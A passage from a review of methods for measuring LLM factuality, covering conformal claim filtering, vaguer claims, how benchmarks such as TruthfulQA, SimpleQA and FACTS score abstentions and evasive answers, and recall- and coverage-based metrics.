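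*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests the filter on answers based on retrieved passages. Its "multi-hop" system searches up to three times and uses what it has found to write the next query. The paper also tests a single-search version for reference. The table gives results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

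| System | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 90.3% | 76.6% |
| Single search, Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 88.6% | 68.4% | 88.2% | 78.7% |
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 22.0% | 8.4% | 93.5% | 90.8% |
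| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 89.0% | 76.9% |
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 85.5% | 78.5% |

With a single search and a 95% target, 96.3% of answers met the guarantee. But 79.0% of all answers were empty, so only about 17% contained claims that were all supported.

Surprisingly, in two of the three systems, a smaller share of the remaining claims was supported under the stricter filter. For the single-search system, the percentages imply that out of every 100 original claims, the 80% target kept about 61 supported and 6.5 unsupported claims, while the 95% target kept about 9.6 and 1.5. Moving from the 80% to the 95% target removed 84% of the remaining supported claims but only 77% of the unsupported ones, which is slightly worse than deleting claims at random.

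One likely reason is the confidence score, which measures relevance rather than truth:

score(claim) = highest value, over all passages, of similarity(question, passage) × similarity(claim, passage)

A claim with the wrong date may resemble a passage almost as closely as the correct version does, so a false claim can score very high.

The other reason is the small sample. Each run used 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. At a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 calibration scores, so the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration half. In half of all possible splits, the highest-scoring unsupported claim overall is in the test half, where it always survives filtering because it scores above the threshold. On average, only about six of the 30 single-search test answers still had any content after filtering, so one such claim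 could noticeably lower the supported share.

The guarantee can still hold because it depends on how many answers have no errors, not on the share of claims that are correct. The remaining answers were also shorter, so each had fewer chances to contain an error. The last column can therefore rise while the share of supported claims falls.

Stricter targets did not always lower the supported share. It rose in four of the six multi-hop tests, which also covered two other question sets. A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), let the model decide when to search again and found a rise in all six tests, including three with the newer GPT-6 Luna. However, content was consistently lost. At the 95% target, only 17% to 60% of the follow-up's answers had any content left.

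Both studies used only 60 questions per test, and their 100 runs split the same 60 answers differently. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether its own claims were supported. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the drop in non-empty answers is too large and too regular to be due to chance in the splits.

### Better confidence scores reduce the loss

If a confidence score ranked every true claim above every false one, the filter would delete only errors. The more often the score ranks false claims above true ones, the more true claims the filter has to delete. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores, choosing weights that kept as many claims as possible. At a 90% target on medical questions, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, starting from the same original answers.

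Small models can score claims as well as large ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that a small model trained to recognize entailment matched or beat general language models at scoring, while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Within the Qwen3 family, the version with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 32 billion.

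They also found that the guarantee can fail when the new answers differ from the calibration data. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of error-free answers fell well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back up, but left many more answers empty.

Another option is to lower the guarantee so that more claims can be kept. Cherian and colleagues' second method sets the guaranteed probability of accuracy separately for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. For a question about how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, whereas a 63% guarantee left almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were correct. This is more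 honest than a uniform 90% guarantee that most answers meet because they contain little, but a patient may not find an answer useful if it has a 37% chance of containing an error.

### Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them

A vaguer version of a claim is at least as likely to be true, so a filter can often keep part of a doubtful claim. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write increasingly general versions of each uncertain claim. They keep the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, and delete the claim only if no version qualifies.

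To compare this with deletion, they needed a measure that doesn't count a vague claim as equal to a precise one. They estimate how far a claim narrows down the possible subjects:

I(claim) = 1 − log(number of entities the claim fits)/log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores 0.

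Goren and colleagues plotted the share of incorrect claims against the share of information kept, and used the area under this curve as an average error rate. For biographies, replacing claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them reduced this area by an average of 21% across five models, and by as much as 36% with GPT-5.2. On more varied factual prompts, the average reduction was 13%. The vaguer texts therefore contained fewer errors, on average, for the same amount of information kept.

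The measure gives low scores to truisms about people in general, but it doesn't account for information already in the question. If a question is about "the English queen Mary I", the claim that she was a queen of England would still score highly, because it is true of very few people.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, combine vaguer claims with a statistical guarantee of accuracy. They sample many answers to a question, group similar ones, and broaden a claim to cover more groups until it is accurate often enough. The seven-billion-parameter model they trained was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. But their grading deliberately doesn't penalize general answers, so the comparison also needs a measure of specificity.

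### Training a model to meet a requested accuracy

These filters work on a finished answer. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained Mistral-7B to write an answer at a requested level of accuracy, from 10% to 100%. A request for 90% means that at least 90% of the facts in one answer should be correct, whereas a conformal target of 90% means that 90% of answers should contain no errors.

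To create the training data, Mistral wrote a biography, GPT-4 split it into facts, and Mistral's probability of answering "True" to each fact served as that fact's confidence score. A program removed the facts with the lowest scores until a large enough share of the rest passed a FActScore check, and GPT-4 merged the remaining facts into a biography. Each of the 3,302 training examples paired a request with a biography that met the request.

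The table shows how often biographies of 183 new people reached the requested level.

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed the requested level of accuracy. Control was also uneven, probably because the model writes much shorter biographies when asked for 100%. A biography with no errors also meets a request for 80%, so users who want at least 80% would do better to ask for 100%.

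Gong and colleagues also plotted informativeness against accuracy. At most levels of accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained more facts than those from prompting alone, although the curves were close. This result depends on how they define informativeness. Their introduction describes it as the number of supported facts relative to length, but their evaluation section counts all facts, correct or not.

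Counting false facts does little harm when two methods have the same accuracy, because the one that produces more facts also produces more correct ones. Dividing by length would be riskier, because one correct fact in five words would score 0.2 per word, twice as much as a 200-word biography with twenty correct facts. Neither definition distinguishes an obvious fact from a useful one.

### Whether the important claims survive

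A filter that keeps half of an answer might delete only background details, or it might delete the sentence that answers the question. Curves based on the share of claims kept look the same in both cases.

In reasoning, a true claim can become useless if the filter removes a claim it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which the ordinary filter deleted the second step, although the third step refers to it. Their method maps which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on. On mathematics problems, it reached a 90% target under this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

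Chen and colleagues, in their study of conformal filtering, test whether a filtered response still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also report the result for only those questions where the original response was sufficient, so that any failure is due to the filter. The test detects the loss of a crucial claim, but it works best when the question has a definite answer.

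Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, reverse the guarantee. Their method builds a summary from a document's own sentences and limits how many important ones it may leave out. A model scores each sentence for importance. For each of 100 labelled documents, the program finds the highest threshold that still keeps a fraction β of the important sentences, then chooses a low enough threshold from this list to ensure that

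P(summary keeps at least a fraction β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

Returning the whole document would trivially satisfy this guarantee, so a good method is one that can remove a lot of text and still meet it. With both the target probability and β at 80%, the method could remove 37% of the sentences in company earnings calls when it used scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Experts had marked only about 10% of the sentences in the calls as important, so most of what remained was unnecessary. With scores from the much smaller Llama3-8B, the method could remove only 13%. Poor scores force this method to keep more unnecessary text to meet its guarantee, whereas they force the accuracy filters to remove more.

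Asking a model directly to keep a given share of the important content was less reliable. GPT-4o mini kept the requested share in only 55 to 70% of its summaries of earnings calls, against a target of 80%. When it instead rewrote the sentences the conformal method selected, it met the target more often with summaries of about the same length, but the guarantee no longer applied.

The guarantee also depends on who decides what is important. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and an administrator may want different details from the same hospital notes, and each can calibrate the method with their own labels. But every sentence labelled important counts equally, so if a document has five of them and β is 80%, a summary can leave out any one, even the most important.

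## How published benchmarks treat short, vague and missing answers

An empty answer satisfies a conformal guarantee because it contains no errors. Designers of public benchmarks also have to decide how to score a refusal or a vague reply, and their rules differ on whether "I don't know" counts as a success, a failure or neither. The choice can change which model ranks first.

### Truth and informativeness in TruthfulQA

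*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. It therefore also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

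The largest version of GPT-3 had the highest truth score of any model, 58%, when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. With the default prompt, 20.4% of its answers were true and 18.2% were both. The truthfulness prompt therefore raised the share of true answers by about 38 percentage points, but the share of true and informative answers by only about 3. For a person with internet access, 94% of answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

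The paper's main finding was that larger models tended to be less truthful. In all four model families, the smallest version did better than the largest on truthfulness alone, but worse when answers also had to be informative.

| Model family | True: smallest | True: largest | True and informative: smallest | True and informative: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0% | 20.4% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
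| GPT-Neo/J | 43.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 35.4% | 29.3% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 58.0% | 54.0% | 8.0% | 19.1% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model output "You smash a mirror," which is true but only repeats the question's premise. The largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

The informativeness score has a low bar, since an answer only needs to be potentially relevant. Lin and colleagues found that their automated judges were strongly biased towards labelling longer answers as informative.

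Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, apply the same two scores to triples. They turn each triple into a sentence, and the possible verdicts are true, false and "I don't know". Truthfulness is the share of verdicts that are correct or "I don't know", and informativeness is the share that are anything except "I don't know". It follows that

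share correct = truthfulness + informativeness − 1

A model with 70% correct verdicts, 10% wrong ones and 20% "I don't know" scores 90% for truthfulness and 80% for informativeness. By this measure, a blind guess counts as informative, and so does a correct verdict on a trivial claim such as (diabetes, is_a, disease).

### Three grades for short answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions. Each question has one short answer, so a model can't earn credit by adding obvious truths. A language model grades each response as correct if it contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "not attempted" otherwise. If a question asked for the exact date of Mary I's death, "in the sixteenth century" wouldn't contradict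 the reference answer, so by this definition it would get the same grade as a refusal.

Other graders treat vague and incomplete answers differently. The SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses "not attempted" only for refusals, expressions of ignorance and replies too vague to make a factual claim. It marks incomplete answers as incorrect, probably including the reply about the sixteenth century. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 instead of 24.8. The benchmark has 6,000 expert-level questions and comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

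Three models from the original SimpleQA results show how much the choice of score matters. The last three columns are calculated from the published shares. In the scores with a penalty, a correct answer earns one point, a question not attempted earns none, and a wrong answer loses one or nine points, depending on the penalty. Totals are per 100 questions, and the best result for each score is in bold.

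| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **38.2%** | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | **44.5%** | **−7.2** | −296 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 22.8% | −13.6 | **−168** |

Each of the four scores ranks the three models differently, and each model comes first at least once. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, although it got the fewest answers right and skipped three-quarters of the questions. A program that refused every question would score 0 and beat all three models under either penalty.

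### Which scores reward guessing

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q. If an error loses p points, the expected gain from answering is q − p(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above p/(1 + p). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile if q is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, if q is above 90%. The same kind of calculation gives a threshold for other scores.

| Score | Answering improves the expected score if q is above | Score for refusing everything |
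|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0 | 0% |
| F-score | Half the current F-score | 0% |
| Points with a penalty of p | p/(1 + p) | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | The current accuracy on attempted questions | Undefined |
| TruthfulQA's truth score | Never | 100% |
| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | Never | 0% (the best possible) |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c/(n + m), which has the same form as F1@K. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing. A model with an F-score of 35% raises its score by answering whenever its confidence is above 17.5%.

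Accuracy on attempted questions follows the same rule as factual precision, with skipped questions in place of deleted claims.

The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* can rise when a model correctly answers a question it would otherwise have skipped. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it skipped. A model with 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 skipped questions has a rate of 30/60, or 50%. If it then answers one of the skipped questions correctly, the rate rises to 30/59, or 50.8%.

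This rate can make two models look more different than they are. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) had 81%, but Haiku answered 16% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, these figures imply that Haiku was right about 42% of the time when it answered and GPT-5 about 44%, so Haiku's lower hallucination rate came from answering less often.

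Jackson and colleagues instead rank models by the Omniscience Index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. They point out that a model that refused every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. The model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them.

### The argument that accuracy scores cause guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech examine confident false answers, the opposite problem to evasive ones. They argue that models keep giving such answers partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. When they asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different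 wrong dates. A random date has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even a random guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" on these benchmarks.

This kind of grading also discourages vagueness. "September 30" might earn the point, while "sometime in autumn" can't, even if it is true.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains false statements.

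"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 9 for t = 0.9 and 3 for t = 0.75. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to t = 2/3.) The paper recommends that the main benchmarks adopt this rule, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

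The argument about incentives is sound, but the evidence that these incentives explain how models behave is less direct. The paper offers proofs and a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment that trains the same model under two grading rules. Accuracy-only grading may encourage guessing, but other parts of training clearly matter too, because developers face much the same public benchmarks and their models still differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. When Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asked 15 models difficult factual questions without a search tool, Gemini 3 Pro left 1.4% unattempted and GPT-5 mini left 67.6%.

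Confidence targets also work best when each question has one answer. In a long text scored claim by claim, a model's confidence in every obvious truth would exceed any target, so each one would earn a point. For open-ended requests such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues' basic framework counts a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, which favours short responses. They say it would be natural to consider degrees of error in such cases.

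### How FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive answers

Some replies avoid the question without refusing to answer it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark with 1,719 requests about supplied documents, scores such replies. Language-model judges decide whether a response is fully supported by the document and, separately, whether it addresses the user's request. A response that doesn't address the request counts as inaccurate, even if the document fully supports it.

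In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but it gives the user no reasons.

Jacovi and colleagues report that the rule lowered scores by 1 to 5%. The average scores of the nine models they tested fell by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The top two models changed places: Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gap between them was within the margin of error both before and after the change. The four models with the highest original scores lost at least 2 points each, and the other five lost at most 1.2. Evasive responses may therefore have slightly raised the leading models' scores.

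The rule catches only some evasive answers, so these small changes don't show that such answers are rare. A response is disqualified only if all three judges reject it. In a test on 450 labelled responses, the judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible ones. (The paper doesn't define these error rates explicitly, but if they measured the opposite error, the judges would have rejected most of the eligible responses.) If so, one judge caught only 19%, and the unanimous vote could not have caught more. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to remove the worst responses while keeping the focus on support.

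The judges that check eligibility also compare each reply with the request alone, without access to the document. They can detect that a reply gives no reasons for a fall in revenue, but not that it gives two minor reasons and omits the main one.

The second version of the benchmark keeps the rule and uses two newer judges. Another test in the same suite, FACTS Multimodal, deals with omissions more directly. For each question about an image, people list the essential facts, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1% of its answers, but came fifth on accuracy because it covered the essential facts less often than the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro came second on accuracy, although it avoided contradictions in only 57.3% of its answers.

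### What developers and leaderboards report in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is a good example of reporting error rates in context. On factual questions without a search tool, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. Mythos 5.1 would have looked better than Mythos 5 if Anthropic had reported only correct answers, and worse if it had reported only errors.

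Anthropic also tests for evasiveness separately from factual errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic card, lists "important omissions" and evasiveness on controversial topics among the failures the company's automated audit tracks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, makes a similar pairing for safety refusals rather than factual accuracy. It plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are with legitimate ones, so a model can't look good by refusing everything.

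A drop in false claims is hard to interpret without the number of claims per answer. According to the *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, OpenAI said when it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. If the older model made 40 claims per answer and 4 were false, a new model with the same 10% error rate could achieve that reduction by making only 19 claims, of which 1.9 would be false on average. The reduction could equally come from answers of the same length with a lower error rate.

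The Artificial Analysis leaderboard publishes accuracy alongside hallucination rate, and the FACTS suite reports accuracy on all questions, accuracy on attempted questions and the share of questions not attempted. A model's rank can change considerably depending on which accuracy measure is used. In the FACTS test without a search tool, GPT-5 mini ranked seventh of 15 on attempted questions but fourteenth on all questions.

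*Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from those on which it should abstain, because an abstention rate alone doesn't show whether the model abstained on the right ones. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and on only 6% of the others, which made it the more useful model.

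### What these reports can't establish about cause

Successive models usually differ in size, training data and several stages of training, so if the newer one makes fewer errors and answers fewer questions, a system card can't show whether a factuality reward caused either change. A high abstention rate on *AA-Omniscience* may also partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, because the benchmark tells models to answer only when they are confident. OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so scores from different cards generally aren't directly comparable.

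Amatya and colleagues could trace a retrained model's higher score on attempted questions to its refusals because they ran a controlled comparison, starting from one model and changing one thing. A developer that can't run such an experiment could still publish the old and new models' grades for each question. If 100 of the old model's wrong answers became 80 refusals and 20 correct answers, readers would know that most of the fall in errors came from refusals, but not which change in training caused it.

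## Measures that score coverage and informativeness together with accuracy

Several recent measures assess both whether an answer's claims are true and how much it covers or tells the reader. They compare the answer with a list of facts, weight its claims by importance, count the aspects of the question it addresses, or grade how specific it is. Each identifies some answers that factual precision scores too highly, but a model can also score well on each with little effort.

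### Recall against facts from retrieved sources

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds a list of facts automatically for each question, much as MINE does for each article. A search program retrieves documents from Wikipedia or Google, and a language model breaks them into short facts and merges duplicates. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid "general statements that apply to many things", so the list should contain few truisms.

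A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, r, which is how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, s, which is how central it is. The ratings give the fact's weight:

w = α·(r − 1)/4 + β·(s − 1)/4

With α and β both set to 1, a fact with top ratings has a weight of 2 and a fact with the lowest ratings has a weight of 0. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer states or clearly implies, divided by the total weight of the list. (The paper defines salience as centrality to the topic, but the prompt defines it as importance for answering the question, so the two ratings probably overlap.)

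In an invented example, the prompt is "Tell me a bio of Mary I of England". One answer gives only obvious facts, that Mary belonged to the English royal family, lived in the sixteenth century and was a woman. A fuller answer makes ten claims, two of them wrong.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight | Obvious answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She became queen in 1553. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No | Yes |
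| She restored Catholicism in England. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | No | Yes |
| Parliament returned her to the line of succession. | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | No | No |
| She married Philip of Spain. | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | No | Yes |
| She belonged to the English royal family. | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| She lived in the sixteenth century. | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |

The obvious answer has a precision of 100%. It covers two of the six facts, for an unweighted recall of 33%, but those two account for only 1.25 of the total weight of 8.5, so its weighted recall is 15%. The fuller answer has a precision of 80% and a weighted recall of 79%. The harmonic mean of precision and weighted recall is 0.26 for the obvious answer and 0.80 for the fuller one.

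But a fact can be important without being informative. "Mary was a queen of England" would probably get top importance ratings, even though it is nearly obvious from the prompt. Adding that fact to both the list and the obvious answer would double the answer's weighted recall to 31%.

### Precision and recall in six models

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a dataset built from web documents. The table gives precision followed by unweighted recall, both in percent.

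| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

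The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. That is true of the biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini had the best F1 there, at 36.8%. (The paper's text gives 44.4%, which is Gemini's recall.)

Some of the precision scores are surprisingly low. Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 35.1% for biographies by Llama-3.1-8B with web search, and 14.0% with Wikipedia as the source, compared with 8.0% here. The check uses only the retrieved documents, and far more claims lacked support than contradicted the evidence, so the score depends partly on how much the search program found.

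The recall formula doesn't penalize length, so the simplest way to raise recall is to write more. On LongFact, the published averages imply about 60 claims per answer for Gemini and 38 for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's recall was 1.8 points higher, but its precision was 10 points lower. Only about two of its roughly 22 extra claims were supported. Jafari and colleagues found a clear trade-off between precision and recall only in very long answers like these.

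A more capable model may score higher on both accuracy and informativeness, so comparing models can hide a trade-off between the two within each model. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that longer responses have lower precision, mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well, which the paper calls "facts exhaustion".

Jafari and colleagues calculated the weighted results for the most important fact alone, the top five, and the whole list. Models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. With only one fact, choosing it by relevance alone often gave lower recall than choosing it by the combined weight, while choosing it by salience alone gave about the same or slightly higher recall. This suggests that models tend to mention the most prominent fact first. With the whole list, relevance mattered more. The study doesn't compare the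 weights with human judgments, so it is better evidence about what models leave out than about whether the weights are right.

### A case where the full list is known

A list built from search results may be incomplete. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids most of this problem by using Formula 1 racing, where timing data determines which pit stops, tyre changes and results an explanation of a team's strategy should mention. The benchmark has 7,253 such tasks in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table compares two of the six large models on a sample of these tasks.

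| Model and language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| grok-4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Of the six models, grok-4.3 had the highest F1 in English but the lowest in Portuguese, even though its Portuguese precision was the highest. Its precision was almost the same in both languages, so an evaluator who looked only at precision would not have noticed that its coverage was almost 50% lower in Portuguese.

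A known list also makes the test easier to learn. Santillana fine-tuned small models on template sentences that state the listed facts, and even a model with one billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.98, higher than any of the large models. Santillana warns that these models may simply be reproducing the template. The check also ignores any kind of claim that is not on the list. One model named a driver's teammate and credited him with a swing in the title fight, neither of which was in the data, and still got perfect precision.

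### Giving more weight to vital claims

Wanner and colleagues use a language model to label each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important for the query, regardless of whether it is true. Precision then counts only the vital claims. For recall, the same model extracts the vital points from source documents and checks whether the answer contains them.

The edited answers described earlier, in which GPT-4o deleted or falsified the most important information, form VITALERRORS, a test set for metrics. Of its 6,733 queries, 3,000 have a single right answer and the rest are open-ended. The table gives average scores for the single-answer queries.

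| Score | Original answer | Key information deleted | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital points | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the key information lowered precision on vital claims by 24 points, four times the drop in FActScore. Deleting that information noticeably lowered only recall. The other two scores barely changed, because deleted claims drop out of their averages.

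The advantage was much smaller for open-ended queries, where falsification lowered precision on vital claims by 7 points and FActScore by 5. This is mostly because answers to open-ended queries contain more vital claims. Original answers to single-answer queries had an average of 4.3, so one false claim lowers precision by about 23 points, while answers to open-ended queries had 11.3, so one false claim lowers it by about 9. It is also less clear which facts in a biography are vital.

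The labels do help with obvious claims. In one example, the model labelled "X is a song" as less important because it didn't answer the query. But an answer made up entirely of such claims might have no vital claims to check, and an evaluator who skipped such answers would fail to penalize the least informative ones.

Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging an answer if any vital claim was unsupported. On single-answer queries, this caught 89.5% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 42.2% of the answers with deletions and 45.0% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. On open-ended queries, a similar check for missing vital points flagged 91.2% of the answers with deletions and 87.2% of the originals, so it barely distinguishes them.

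A weighted average over all claims would avoid the sharp line between vital and other claims, but Wanner and colleagues do not settle how to set the weights. They tried weights that decrease steadily down the ranking, and note that this assumes each claim is strictly more important than the next, which is rarely true.

### Covering each aspect of a question

An answer can contain many important facts that all concern the same side of a question. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, give the example of a reply about the health effects of coffee that describes its benefits accurately but never mentions anxiety or disrupted sleep. Their method, ICAT, finds the supported claims in an answer and matches them to a list of aspects. Coverage, C, is the share of aspects that have at least one supported claim. With P for factual precision, the combined score is

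ICAT = (1 + β²)·P·C/(β²·P + C)

β determines how much coverage counts. An answer with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.4 scores 0.55 when β is 1, 0.45 when β is 2, and 0.72 when β is 0.5.

ICAT rewards breadth but not depth, because a model can get full coverage by writing one true sentence, even a vague one, for each aspect. "Coffee can affect sleep" could count as covering sleep, and adding how much coffee, how late in the day and for whom would not raise coverage.

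To validate the method, Samarinas and colleagues had three people mark which aspects appeared in each answer to a sample of 50 queries. The best automatic version used aspects written by people and had a 70-billion-parameter model match claims to them. Its coverage scores correlated with the human ones at 0.42 when it checked claims against a stored collection of web pages, and at 0.53 when it used web search. When a language model also wrote the aspects, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.06, respectively. BERTScore recall, a much simpler measure of similarity between the answer and the human-written aspects, had a correlation of 0.29.

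Samarinas and colleagues reply that the machine-written aspects were more complete, so human labels based on the shorter list were not a fair test. They may be right, but the fully automatic version, which would be the easiest to use on new questions, still has little evidence to support it.

### Rubrics for questions with many good answers

A fixed list works badly for a question such as which dishes use a certain ingredient, since no particular dish is essential. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* addresses this in GAMUT, a Meta benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs. For a list of seven dishes, one check might require the answer to name at least two, and less important checks give credit for each dish named. In GAMUT, 86% of the questions have a list of this kind. Other checks test whether the steps of a process are in the right order.

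Each check belongs to one of three tiers, with weights of 0.6 for critical content, 0.3 for valuable content and 0.1 for context. If an answer meets m checks in a tier, partly meets h, omits o and contradicts x, its score for the tier is

(m + 0.5h − 2x)/(m + h + o + 2x)

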